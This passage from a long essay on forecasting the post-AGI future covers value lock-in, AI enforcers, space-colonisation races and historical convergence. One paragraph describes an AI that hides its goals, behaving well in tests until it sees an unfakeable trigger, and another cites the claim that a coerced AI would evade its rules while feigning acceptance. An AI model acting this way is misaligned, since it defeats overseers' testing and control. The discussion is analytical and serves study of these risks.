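MacAskill argues that values could stop changing even though they have changed constantly throughout history, just as a roulette ball moves wildly before it settles into one slot. He examines the causes of past change and asks which of them technology could remove.

Death has limited how long rulers can hold power, but digital minds need not age, and medicine might stop ageing in humans. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who copies his mind and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with himself. The evidence on how much death has mattered is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues report Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and Communist China. They also report Anders Sandberg's analysis, which indicates that the average dictator would rule for only four more years without ageing. Both could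 be right if coups, wars and revolts remove most dictators, and only the most secure stay in power until they die. In that case, immortality would do little to keep a ruler in power unless an enforcer also protected him.

Rulers could also design their successors. MacAskill expects that most beings created after AGI will be AIs, and that their makers will choose their preferences. A dictator could have subjects made to sincerely admire him, and then he would not need secret police to keep them loyal. Moral views could become fixed even without a dictator, if everyone who creates a new mind gives it the morality of the day. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress also depends on new generations holding different views, it could stop.

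People might also edit their own minds. A religious believer could make his faith immune to evidence, and someone who chose to obey a teacher could make himself want to go on obeying. MacAskill worries most about this when the people who do it will hold power for a very long time. But self-modification could also speed up change, because people who enjoy novelty could use it to become less and less like their former selves.

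Other developments would make events less likely to upset a ruler's plans. At technological maturity, when a civilisation has discovered essentially everything it can, no new invention can overturn the existing order. Better forecasting and stronger infrastructure would prevent many mistakes and natural shocks. A global hegemon would have no foreign rivals. MacAskill does not think a world dictator would necessarily settle the future permanently, since the dictator might give up power or change his mind. But a dictator never has to listen to anyone who disagrees with him.

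Values could last even without a hegemon if defence were much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks this may be true between star systems, so whoever first settled a system could keep it indefinitely. Settlement could begin early, since he estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output could send small probes to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies. If each system went to whoever reached it first, the groups with the most power at that time would get the most stars, while an auction would favour the richest. The rule for dividing up space could therefore be a starting condition with very long-lasting effects.

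### How small the risk has to be

Over a million years, even a very small risk adds up. The following two calculations illustrate this but are not estimates of real risks.

Suppose that a value faces the same probability *p* of disappearing in every century. A million years is 10,000 centuries, so for the value to have an even chance of lasting that long,

(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.5

which gives *p* ≈ 0.0000693, or about 1 in 14,400 per century. If the risk were 1 per cent per century, the chances would already be even after about 6,900 years.

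For comparison, Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of killing all humans or ending civilisation for good. That risk alone, repeated every century, would leave a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. They think a civilisation of machines would be much safer, because biological diseases would not affect it and it could survive years of darkness after an asteroid impact if it had power sources that did not depend on the Sun. But the 1 in 14,400 figure has to cover every risk, including revolts, design errors and changes of mind, and no human institution has existed long enough to demonstrate a risk anywhere near that low.

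The risk need not be that low at the start. A government that expects to stay in power for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity. Finnveden and colleagues also expect that an institution could gradually become more stable by improving its protection.

Whether this works depends on how the risk per period changes. The table compares a risk that stays at 10 per cent with one that starts at 10 per cent and halves each period.

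| Periods completed | Years since the start | Survival if the risk stays at 10% | Survival if the risk halves each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 150 | 66% | 82% |
| 7 | 1,270 | 48% | 81% |
| 20 | about 10.5 million | 12% | 81% |
| No end | For ever | 0% | 81% |

If the risk of failure stays at 10 per cent per period, the risk per year keeps halving, because each period is twice as long as the last. Even so, the institution is more likely than not to have failed after seven periods. It has roughly a 17 per cent chance of ruling for a million years, but it will certainly fail eventually.

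If the risk per period also halves, the total of all the risks is finite:

10% + 5% + 2.5% + 1.25% + … = 20%

The chance of lasting for ever is then

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

Nearly all the danger comes in the first 150 years. A worse beginning makes a large difference. If the initial risk is 30 per cent and halves in the same way, the institution has only about a 51 per cent chance of lasting indefinitely. The risk must also fall quickly enough. If it went from 10 per cent to a half of that, then a third, then a quarter and so on, the institution would have a 69 per cent chance of completing 20 periods, but it would eventually fail because the risks would add up without limit.

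MacAskill's description of a government that keeps extending its power leaves open which of these patterns applies. A government that only renews its position faces a roughly constant risk of failure. The risk falls fast enough only if each period permanently removes causes of failure, as ending ageing or defeating the last rival might.

In the earlier example of the track hypothesis, the expected track had a probability of 0.63. If the value then has an 81 per cent chance of lasting, the probability that it governs the distant future is 0.63 × 0.81 ≈ 0.51. If the risk instead stays constant at 10 per cent, the probability is about 0.08 after 10.5 million years.

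### Whether a learning system can keep its values

Human values change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. Finnveden and colleagues think that developers who understood training well could remove or reduce many of these causes of change in an AGI. New information is the hardest to deal with, because an AGI enforcer must learn about the world to do its job. If its values are spread across its habits of thought, as they seem to be in people, learning may shift them. Error correction does not prevent this, because it ensures only that the machine processes its data correctly, and the shift would come from correct processing.

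Hanson raised a related doubt in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), his review of MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe the Future*. He pointed out that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal too, yet their values often change greatly. He added that software can run forever in principle, but in practice it decays and its values often change. He saw good reasons to doubt that an AGI would keep its values in a separate module that nothing else could affect.

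An institution can guard against drift in its systems by resetting them to an earlier state, having less experienced copies supervise the experienced ones, and taking a majority vote among many copies. A vote works well against random drift. If each of 100 copies has a small, independent chance of going astray, the majority will almost certainly stay loyal. It does not help when the same experience changes most of the copies. If 95 of the 100 hear a new argument and conclude that the constitution is wrong, they will outvote the other five.

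The institution would then have to decide whether its enforcers had drifted or had learned something. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a less informed copy could hear a summary of the reasoning and judge whether it broke a rule the founders never wanted broken. A very cautious institution could instead ban the argument, stop all philosophy or, in the extreme, stop technological progress so that no new dilemmas arose. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. That seems reasonable for an institution prepared to stagnate, but it is much less clear for one that wants to keep exploring.

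An enforcer might also hide its real goals. It could behave well in every test and wait for a signal that its testers cannot fake, such as the factors of a very large number, which are hard to find but easy to check. The testers could supervise it whenever it met an input they had never been able to generate, or inspect its internal computations for signs of deceit. Inspection depends on how well people, or other AI systems, learn to read those computations.

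*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and rejects the idea of an enforcer with imposed values. On this account, an AI that responds to reasons will treat rules it learned under threat of modification as external constraints, and will look for ways around them while pretending they are its deepest principles. Values would last only if the AI came to hold them as its own, as people value their own freedom and respect that of others. The objection is strong if training only teaches a system to avoid punishment, but weaker if training shapes what the system wants, because there may then be no earlier desires for the rules to suppress.

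Even if the objection is correct, it does not imply that the future stays open. Finnveden and colleagues expect that failed alignment would probably lead to a world ruled by misaligned AI, not a human world without stable institutions. The forecaster would then have to find out what the AI systems had come to value during training, which may be much harder than finding out what their owners wanted.

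### Rivals

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky (2021) calls lock-in one of the weakest points in his case that this may be the most important century for humanity. He had argued that digital people could live in environments that reset themselves whenever a ruler lost power or a religion lost its dominance. He expects technology to weaken many sources of instability, including death, the turnover of generations, natural events and the limited reach of governments. Technology may also leave less to improve, giving governments less reason to change. He thinks competition between societies is the source of instability that technology is least likely to remove.

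Hanson had already made this argument in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* (2021). A totalitarian government has to pay for spies, restrict useful news and limit contact between its subjects, so it tends to lose to rivals that don't. Replacing working ems with copies from generations ago would put a ruler at an even greater disadvantage, because the copies would know how to work only in an economy that no longer existed.

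Karnofsky replied in the comments that a reset could restore people's minds while keeping the results of their research, and that some things might be locked in with little sacrifice. Hanson himself gave a trivial example, the colour of ems' virtual wallpaper. Fixing the official religion or the name of the ruling family might weaken a society little more than that, but a ban on new technology would weaken it a great deal. If rivalry continues, then, the founders' values should survive best, and be most useful for forecasting, in matters that hardly affect economic or military strength.

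Hanson and Karnofsky also agreed on when lock-in would be a serious danger. Hanson worried about a world government, which has no outside competitors, and about places where defence takes far fewer resources than attack. He thought the dense em cities would make a world government more likely. Karnofsky added that the first society to develop advanced AI might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months, and that the major powers might divide up the galaxy by agreement. The likelihood of these outcomes is still disputed, because Hanson thinks the main route to a single dominant power is a sudden leap by one AI system, which he considers very unlikely.

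In his 2022 review he also expected even a hegemon on Earth to meet competing aliens in about a billion years. That is an objection to the claim that an outcome will last "for ever", but it hardly affects a forecast for the next ten million years.

Karnofsky distinguishes three kinds of long-run future. In the first, governments lock in whatever they choose. In the second, military competition fills the galaxy with the most productive and aggressive beings. That outcome would also be fairly predictable, though not from anyone's values. In the third, the world stays free and dynamic, perhaps because people acted deliberately at the beginning to prevent the first two. So even an open future might depend on what people wanted at the transition and had the power to arrange.

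### From possible to likely

Finnveden and colleagues make claims about what is feasible but say little about what will probably happen. They allow that almost nobody may want an institution whose goal its founders could never change, and that most people might reach fairly similar moral views after enough thought, which would make the choice of founders matter less. But they note that stability might also come about without much effort if technology were mature, people did not die, and anyone could easily align AI with any goal.

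One argument for eventual lock-in is that even a small yearly chance of it makes it very likely over a long enough period. If every year brings a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering a state that nobody leaves, the chance of having entered one is 63 per cent after 1,000 years and over 99.99 per cent after 10,000. This assumes that the state is permanent, and the objections about drift and rivals are reasons to doubt that.

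MacAskill goes further and thinks events within the lifetimes of people now alive are reasonably likely to have such lasting effects. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary for its newsletter, he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over 1 in 3. He expects this would turn a small lead into a decisive one. Leaders would want protection from new weapons and radical ideas, and the surveillance they set up for a few dangerous years could keep them in power afterwards. If they also expected to live for centuries, they would have a selfish reason to stay.

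His overall estimate is that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. Suppose, to illustrate, that the future will be worth either 100 or 0 with equal probability. The variance is

0.5 × 0.5 × 100² = 2,500

If the variance falls by a third, to about 1,670, one outcome has a probability of 79 per cent and the other 21 per cent. In this simple case, an observer who had seen the whole century would have moved from even odds to nearly four to one. That is a large shift for a single century, but much smaller than the track hypothesis would suggest. The estimate of a third is MacAskill's personal judgement rather than the result of a model.

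He attributes most of the fall to things other than human extinction and AI takeover. One reason is that extinction may not leave our part of space empty. He thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if most other mammals survived, and gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle the region if no species on Earth did. If both chances are 50 per cent, the chance that another civilisation replaces ours is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75 per cent. On these figures, extinction would mostly change who occupies the region, as a change of hegemon would.

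Critics have questioned the assumptions behind the estimate. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which is easy to shape now but may set. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) describes three of his claims as contentious: that society is plastic at present, that people can shape its future values, and that early plasticity gives way to rigidity. Earlier transitions provide some evidence about the last claim, but the mechanisms for rigidity that depend on AGI have no historical examples.

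Hanson worries that attempts to prevent a bad lock-in could cause one. MacAskill wants humanity to reach a safe and stable condition and then debate its values for a long time, perhaps centuries, before doing anything irreversible. He accepts that this would mean locking in some institutions to keep other things open. Hanson replies that any central power strong enough to limit competition for that long would also be strong enough to make its own values permanent. Whether it did so would depend on who controlled it and how they could lose control, and MacAskill's good intentions do not determine either.

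Waiting also rules out some bargains, because they are possible only while the future is uncertain. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues on these grounds against the common advice to delay all long-lasting agreements. Suppose that two powers each have an even chance of becoming the hegemon. Both might agree today that the winner will leave the loser a tenth of all resources. Once one of them has won, it has no selfish reason to offer anything. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* proposes limits on such deals, including a cap on the share of future resources that anyone can stake and a way to cancel agreements that were clearly misconceived when the parties made them. If the powers made such a deal and could enforce it, the next era would reflect a mixture of their values, and a forecaster would need to know the terms as well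 as the winner.

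## The view that competition and physical limits lead to the same era from any start

On the fourth position, the future hardly depends on which power wins. Any winner has to obey the laws of physics, needs matter and energy for almost any purpose, and may lose to rivals who use them better. If these pressures are strong enough, every starting condition in the earlier table leads to the same era, and a forecaster can predict that era without knowing how it began.

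### Limits on what any mind can do

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Nielsen argued that people still know little about what the laws of physics allow, and that they can learn more without knowing which machines will exist in the future. He was answering a claim he had often met, that a dominant AI will make possible anything those laws allow, so there is no point in thinking further.

One of his examples is special relativity, which implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past. Nobody has seen any sign of such messages, so Nielsen thought faster-than-light communication very probably impossible, even for a superintelligence. In 1982 two groups of researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. Computer science adds other limits. One example is Succinct Circuit Value,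 the problem of working out the output of an enormous circuit from a short description of it. Neither ordinary nor quantum computers can solve it efficiently, and even modest cases would take more time and memory than anyone could supply.

Physical limits can exclude whole classes of future. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the stars of the Milky Way together give out roughly 10³⁷ watts. If energy use grew by 1 per cent a year, it would match the output of the galaxy after

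ln(10³⁷ ÷ (2 × 10¹³)) ÷ ln(1.01) ≈ 5,500 years

By then nobody could have travelled more than 5,500 light-years, and the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across. Even a civilisation that could turn whole stars into energy could keep growing for less than 3,000 more years. Growth of this kind must therefore end within about 8,000 years, whoever is in charge and whatever they want.

We can predict much less about society from physics. Sending a message to a settlement 1,000 light-years away and getting a reply takes at least 2,000 years, so no distant ruler could govern it day to day. The settlers might be independent, or they might live under a copy of the AGI enforcer that MacAskill imagines, with the same constitution as everyone else. The ban on copying quantum states would not prevent such a copy, because it does not apply to an AI stored as ordinary data.

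### Different aims, the same means

Bostrom forecast that a superintelligence would colonise space whatever its goal, since it would need matter and energy whether it wanted to produce park benches or happiness. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued more generally that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself, keep its goal unchanged and acquire resources, unless its designers took care to prevent this. This idea is usually called instrumental convergence, because agents with different goals would converge on the same means of achieving them.

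The argument is weak for aims that limited resources can satisfy. A ruler who wants a peaceful and beautiful Earth might secure the solar system and expand no further. Nielsen also doubted that great intelligence leads to dominance. The physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and humans and bacteria both have a good claim to be dominant on Earth. An AI might likewise dominate a niche that people do not occupy. But if its aims had no upper limit, it would eventually have a use for the resources in the human niche as well.

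Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, points out that people with very different worldviews agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy because these help with most aims. This agreement doesn't show that they would want the same kind of future. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter both want cures for diseases. Once they have them, the first might turn life into a uniform state of bliss with hardly any desires left, which the second would consider nearly worthless.

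MacAskill and Moorhouse compare people with different goals to walkers who set out from the same spot in different directions. If two walkers' directions differ by 10 degrees, they are 1.7 metres apart after 10 metres and 17 miles apart after 100 miles. Instrumental convergence should therefore predict the start of an era, when everyone is gathering resources, better than the later part, when they use them.

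Agents with different goals may also gather resources on different scales. In Forethought's example, Alice wants to own as many books as possible and Bob wants to be well read. Both buy books, but Alice ends up with far more, including many she will never open.

### A one per cent advantage

Competition might also shape the later part of the era. Suppose agents copy themselves, the copies differ slightly and pass on their differences, and there are not enough resources for all of them. The agents that multiply fastest will then become the majority, whatever anyone wanted at the start.

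Suppose that there are a million slow agents for every fast one, and that the fast group grows by 1 per cent more each year. After *t* years the number of fast agents for every slow one is

0.000001 × 1.01ᵗ

| Years | Fast agents for every slow one | Fast agents' share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 1,388 | 1 | 50% |
| 1,850 | 99 | 99% |
| 2,777 | 1,000,000 | 99.9999% |

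The fast group would be hardly noticeable for a thousand years, but less than nine centuries later it would include nearly everyone. Starting at one in a billion instead of one in a million would delay the takeover by only about 700 years. So the initial numbers matter little in the long run, provided that the advantage lasts.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom worried that beings that spend part of their resources on things they enjoy might lose to beings that spend everything on work and reproduction, and that the winners might not be conscious.

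The table leaves out the limit on resources, however. Total growth has to stop when resources run out, which may happen before the fast group is in the majority. After that, the fast group can grow only by taking over what others hold or by replacing those that fail. If the slow agents can defend what they have, the shares stop changing, and each group's share depends on who claimed the resources first.

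### The race to the stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models a race of this kind. Colonists send small craft, which he calls seeds, to oases such as stars. A seed that arrives safely builds a colony, which later launches seeds of its own. Nobody can enforce property rights over an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever lands first.

Hanson shows that at the leading edge, each colony's seeds should on average found exactly one new colony. If they founded more than one, some colonists could leave earlier or fly faster, accept heavier losses and still maintain their numbers. Those colonists would then become the new leading edge.

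In an example with invented numbers, every journey is 10 light-years long. Patient colonists stay for 200 years and then launch 1,000 seeds at half the speed of light. One seed in ten survives, so each colony founds 100 more, and the frontier advances 10 light-years every 220 years. Hasty colonists stay for only 50 years and launch 100 seeds at 80 per cent of the speed of light. Only one of each colony's seeds survives, but the frontier advances 10 light-years every 62.5 years, about 3.5 times as fast.

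In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) describes winners who would put nearly everything into growth and travel, have few luxuries, and ignore what happened to an oasis after their seeds had left. He assumes that technology has stopped improving, that no aliens are in the way, and that no seed can reliably and rapidly cross a million light-years in a single voyage. He cautiously gives this set of assumptions at least a 5 per cent chance of applying well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years.

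Selection also needs many generations. *Space races* points out that Hanson's model has short journeys and many generations, whereas colonists who settle over long distances go through only a few. Crossing the galaxy in steps of 10 light-years takes 10,000 generations, enough for a 1 per cent advantage per generation to multiply a group's relative numbers by about 10⁴³. Steps of 1,000 light-years take only 100 generations, and the same advantage then multiplies the group's relative numbers by only 2.7.

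### Colonists who wait

The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) raises an objection that applies even to a long race. It describes two civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. The Locusts care only about expanding as fast as possible, while the Eudaimonians want to fill the stars with people who lead rich and happy lives. The Eudaimonians can expand almost as fast as the Locusts if they wait to create those lives until they have reached the farthest galaxies they can.

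The delay puts them at very little disadvantage. A seed already has to carry an AI and vast technical data, so an instruction to create happy lives later might add a billionth to its memory and slow it by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, far less than the effect of chance events such as collisions. This handicap would eventually decide the race in an endless universe, but the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race ends before the handicap matters.

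A reply in the comments, apparently Hanson's, accepts the argument but says the plan requires a lot of foresight and self-control. Reflective Disequilibrium answers that self-control is easier to program into a machine than to find in a human. Error correction should also keep the instruction intact for much longer than genes stay the same. The plan still depends on somebody wanting the happy lives enough to write the instruction before the seeds leave.

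If the objection is right, competition eliminates impatience but leaves many different final aims. Forethought finds a similar effect in ordinary saving. People who care about the distant future tend to invest more, so their share of wealth grows. Some of them are altruists, but a patient person could equally have a selfish aim, such as filling a galaxy with shrines to himself.

Hanson's account also leaves values undetermined behind the frontier. The race selects only weakly against colonies that leave a few settlers behind, and invasion would take so many resources that the first to stay could keep their oasis indefinitely. Hanson concludes that for a long time after the wave has passed, life in a region depends on the somewhat arbitrary choices of those who stayed. By his earlier reasoning, most of the colonised volume eventually lies far behind the frontier. The competitive argument may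 therefore predict the way of life in a thin outer shell but little about life elsewhere.

The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, whom Hanson quotes, argued that selection works in the opposite direction. They thought that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves soon after they invent weapons powerful enough to do it. Only peaceful ones would last long enough to colonise much of the galaxy, and they would have little wish to. This also implies convergence, but on a quiet galaxy instead of a crowded one. Their argument is harder to believe than Hanson's because it requires every state and individual in a surviving civilisation to be peaceful, whereas Hanson's race can begin with a few who are not, unless something keeps those few at home.

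### What could stop the race

A hegemon or a binding agreement could keep would-be colonists at home. Hanson imagines a strong and stable central government that makes all colonists share nearly the same personality and prevent their neighbours and descendants from changing. Colonisation would then be slow if the colonists wanted it to be. Bostrom argued in 2004 that, under certain conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could keep evolution from eliminating what people value.

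The government would have to act in time. Suppose that rebels leave at half the speed of light, and that a century later the government has ships that fly at 90 per cent of the speed of light. The rebels are then 50 light-years ahead, but the government's ships gain 0.4 light-years every year and catch up after 125 years. But if technology has stopped improving, the government's ships are no faster than the rebels' and never catch them.

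Hanson therefore thinks that the crucial era for coordination starts when competitive colonisation first becomes possible. Coordination then becomes steadily harder as growth and innovation near the Earth slow. Once enough different colonists are far enough away, threats and rewards from the centre cannot reach them in time, and selection determines how they behave. Whether this happens depends on how many powers can launch seeds during that era and whether they can bind one another.

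An agreement would have to cover nearly everyone who could leave, because a group that starts as one in a million can become the majority if its advantage lasts, as the table shows. A treaty that 99 per cent of the powers obey might delay the race without changing who wins.

### Whether reflection leads to the same values

Some people expect values to converge for another reason. They think anyone who reflects for long enough will discover what is right and want to do it. This view implies that even a world dictator might well bring about an excellent future. MacAskill and Moorhouse found that a surprising number of people who read their drafts held it.

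Moral views seem to have converged in recent centuries. For example, most governments that are not democracies now claim to be. Forethought suggests explanations that give little reason to expect this convergence to continue. One is pressure to conform. The Mormon Church had long endorsed polygamy, but in 1890, after intense pressure from the American government, its president said he had received a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Another possible explanation is that liberal values spread because they suit economies that depend on human work, in which case they may lose that support once machines do the work.

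Abundance might help, because people who have everything they want for themselves could spend the rest on others. But the evidence so far is discouraging, since billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year. They own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, so they give away about 6 per cent of that income.

The main argument against moral convergence is that even if there are objective moral truths, people might not be guided by them. The correct view may strike most people as strange or even alien. They might accept it without acting on it, or prefer not to learn it if believing it would change what they want.

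If there are no such truths, little remains to pull people towards the same view. Even two people who both want as much happiness as possible must agree on what happiness is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best. Suppose that there are ten such questions and an 80 per cent chance of agreement on each. If the answers are independent, the chance of agreement on all ten is

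0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that widespread convergence on the right values, with the motivation to act on them, is unlikely. But they set a demanding standard by asking whether convergence would lead to a mostly-great future, which MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, defines as one with at least half the value of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. For a forecaster, convergence on the same mistake would be just as useful. Two societies that agreed on eight questions out of ten might also look alike from outside, even if each thought the other had wasted most of its resources. The dilemma therefore counts more heavily against an excellent future than against a predictable one.

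It also casts doubt on the common compromise view that humans would agree with one another after reflection but AIs would not agree with humans. Forethought argues that shared human preferences are too vague to settle so many questions. Either something about the world leads very different minds to the same view, or even humans will end up disagreeing. Whether people or machines hold power at the transition matters much less in the first case, while in the second it matters a great deal, as does which people hold power.

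Even if nearly all members of a society agree about values, they might not get what they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse name evolutionary forces as one possible obstacle. If nobody can enforce the common view, the few who reject it could still be the first to settle other star systems.

### A shared shape with different contents

The outward shape of an era can therefore be easier to predict than its values. Suppose that the next civilisation spreads to other stars with probability 0.9 whatever the starting condition, while its values follow the invented table with four starting conditions and four eras. The forecaster has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the expansion, whether or not she knows the starting condition. Learning the starting condition reduces her uncertainty about the values from 2 bits to 0.85.

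But the probability of expansion is unlikely to be the same from every start. Suppose that any given power has a 60 per cent chance of wanting to expand. If a hegemon controls all launches, the probability of expansion is 0.6. If ten rivals can each launch seeds and decide independently, the probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.9999

Real rivals would influence one another, so the true figure would be lower. Expansion is close to certain in this example only because there are many competitors, and the number of competitors is a starting condition.

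## What farming, industry and evolution experiments show about starting conditions

Humanity's transitions to farming and to industry offer indirect evidence about how much starting conditions matter, since no one has observed civilisations competing to settle space. Farming began separately in many places, so historians can compare how farming societies developed from different starts. Industry began only once, in Britain, and every later industrial country could copy an earlier one. But several economists published predictions as the first factories opened, and historians can now check them against what happened. In evolution experiments, biologists can also restart a population from an earlier point and let it evolve again, which historians cannot do with societies.

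### Farming from a dozen starts

People took up farming and settled in villages independently in about a dozen regions after the climate stabilized at the end of the last Ice Age (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020, *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*). In many of these regions the population then grew fast, and towns followed. Wealth inequality usually rose too.

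The Americas are the most useful case, because their people had almost no contact with the Old World for more than ten thousand years. When Spanish soldiers reached the Aztec capital in 1519, they readily recognised its kings, priests, markets, taxes and professional army. States had developed independently on both sides of the ocean, though with some differences. The Incas, for example, ruled millions of people without writing or coins and kept their accounts on knotted cords.

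In *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (2018), Turchin, Currie and colleagues tried to measure how similar such societies were. They used Seshat, a database that historians and archaeologists helped compile. They chose 30 areas in ten parts of the world and recorded the political units that held each area at 100-year intervals, from the beginnings of agriculture to 1800 or 1900. This gave them 414 societies, from villages to empires. They collected 51 variables for each society and combined them into nine scores for population, territory, size of the largest city, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing, kinds of text, and money.

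Nine scores make each society a point in a space of nine dimensions. The team then looked for the straight line through that space along which the points are most spread out, a method called principal component analysis. If the scores had nothing to do with one another, the best line would capture about a ninth of the variation, or 11 per cent. It captured 77.2 per cent. The figure depends on how closely each score follows the line, and Shin and colleagues list the correlations, which run from 0.80 for money to 0.93 for population. The average of their squares is

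(0.93² + 0.85² + 0.89² + 0.90² + 0.88² + 0.88² + 0.87² + 0.92² + 0.80²) ÷ 9 ≈ 0.776

which is the published share apart from rounding. So a society with a large population nearly always had officials, public works and records to match.

Turchin and colleagues also tested whether this held across regions. They left out one region at a time, used the others to work out how each of the nine scores depends on the other eight, and then predicted the missing region's scores. On their scale, 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The median result was 0.62 over all regions, but it ranged widely, with 0.91 for North America, 0.74 for South America and only 0.08 for Southeast Asia. The American results are impressive, although they come from just 16 societies, and one of the nine predictions for South America was far worse than guessing the average.

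This supports the convergence view for the outward features of an era. But the formulas predict some features of a society from others at the same date, so they do not show what a village will become, which is the kind of forecast needed for a singularity.

### What the single line hides

Shin and colleagues reanalysed the data and objected that one line can capture most of the variation and still miss an interesting pattern. In their example, the points lie on a long, regular wave. The best straight line runs along the middle and accounts for 98 per cent of the spread, but it does not show the wave. They found that societies in Seshat tended to grow in size first, then improve their writing, records and money, and then grow again. Nearly all the Old World areas followed this course, but those in the Americas did not. Societies differed most in the middle stage and became much more alike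 later.

The late convergence may partly result from how the societies were measured. The scores describe premodern societies, so a state with coins, books and a bureaucracy is already close to the maximum on many of them, even if it still differs greatly from its neighbours. Shin and colleagues also observe that the original team chose features one would expect to rise together. A database of marriage rules, gods and ideas about justice might not have produced one dominant line.

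Researchers disagree on whether the societies fall into groups. Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, sorted 271 of them into two broad types with five smaller clusters. Shin and colleagues (2020) saw a similar division along the main line but attributed it to how the database samples history, with each region starting at a different time and from a different level.

Of about 21,000 data points, 3,700 had too little evidence for even a rough value. Turchin and colleagues filled the gaps with many different sets of plausible values and repeated the analysis on each. This method is reasonable, but it can't recover the missing facts. In *Historians respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, Slingerland and colleagues (2020) raised serious concerns about how the Seshat team turns historical sources into numbers. They were criticizing a different Seshat paper, about gods who punish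 wrongdoing, which Whitehouse and colleagues later retracted because of how they had treated missing data. In *A New Era in the Study of Global History Is Born*, Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues (2020) replied to complaints about the roles of research assistants and experts and about values copied from one period to another. Independent checks are scarce, since six of the eight quantitative works on the growth of social complexity counted in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* use Seshat.

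Even if societies converged on similar outward forms, they did so at different times, and that had enormous consequences. The Valley of Oaxaca in Mexico reached roughly the same level of social complexity around AD 1000 as Upper Egypt had around 3600 BC, some 4,600 years earlier. Turchin and colleagues think that the lower complexity of American societies at the time of contact may help to explain why Europeans could invade and colonise the Americas. Societies on the two continents had been developing in similar ways, and both had kings, but the continent that was further along took over the other.

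There are two reasons for caution in applying this to a singularity. The dozen starts had a great deal in common, above all the same species with the same needs and lifespans, whereas the agents of the next era may not be human. And farming is a single transition. Laplace's rule of succession, which begins by treating every possible frequency as equally likely, says that after one success in one trial the chance of another is

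(1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2) ≈ 67 per cent

So even if farming converged completely, that alone would justify only moderate confidence that the next transition will do the same.

### Whether values follow the energy supply

The historian Ian Morris argued in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) that values, which the nine scores do not cover, also converge, because the way a society captures energy largely determines which values work. In his account, foragers dislike steep differences of rank and wealth, which are of little use to small bands that live by sharing and moving, and they accept a fair amount of violence. Farmers need people to obey, work and defend property, so they regard kings, masters and husbands as natural superiors. Societies that burn fossil fuels need mobile, educated workers of both sexes. They reject political and sexual hierarchy, tolerate some inequality of wealth and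 are unusually hostile to violence. Morris argued that societies whose values do not suit their energy supply lose out to those whose values do.

If Morris is right, a forecaster who knows how the next era will capture energy can predict something about its values without knowing who wins. The book includes replies from four critics. The classicist Richard Seaford argued that Morris's slogan is itself ideology typical of our age. The historian Jonathan Spence asked what life in these societies was like, and doubted that broad measures of values could capture it. The novelist Margaret Atwood asked what would happen to our values if civilisation collapsed.

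The philosopher Christine Korsgaard raised the objection that matters most for prediction. She distinguished the values people happen to hold from the values they ought to hold, but argued that the two are connected, because people who value something think it really is worth valuing. A farmer who came to believe that he honoured his king only because farming societies need kings would find it hard to go on honouring him. So people who recognise the process that Morris describes may not follow it, and a civilisation that studies its own values closely, as a superintelligent one could, might escape it altogether.

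Morris's pattern also holds only on average. Classical Athens lived by farming and gave its male citizens an equal vote, though it kept slaves and excluded women. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were industrial powers but dictatorships. Morris can reply that such exceptions lost, and in the long run many did. But exceptions can last for decades or centuries, so the pattern is of limited use to people living through one.

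### What the plough left behind

Farmers have also differed in their values, and this may be because they used different tools. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested an idea of the economist Ester Boserup. Pulling or controlling a plough takes much more strength than using a hoe or digging stick, and is much harder to combine with looking after small children. In plough societies men therefore worked the fields and women worked at home, and people came to think of this as the natural order. Boserup suggested that this belief persisted after people stopped farming.

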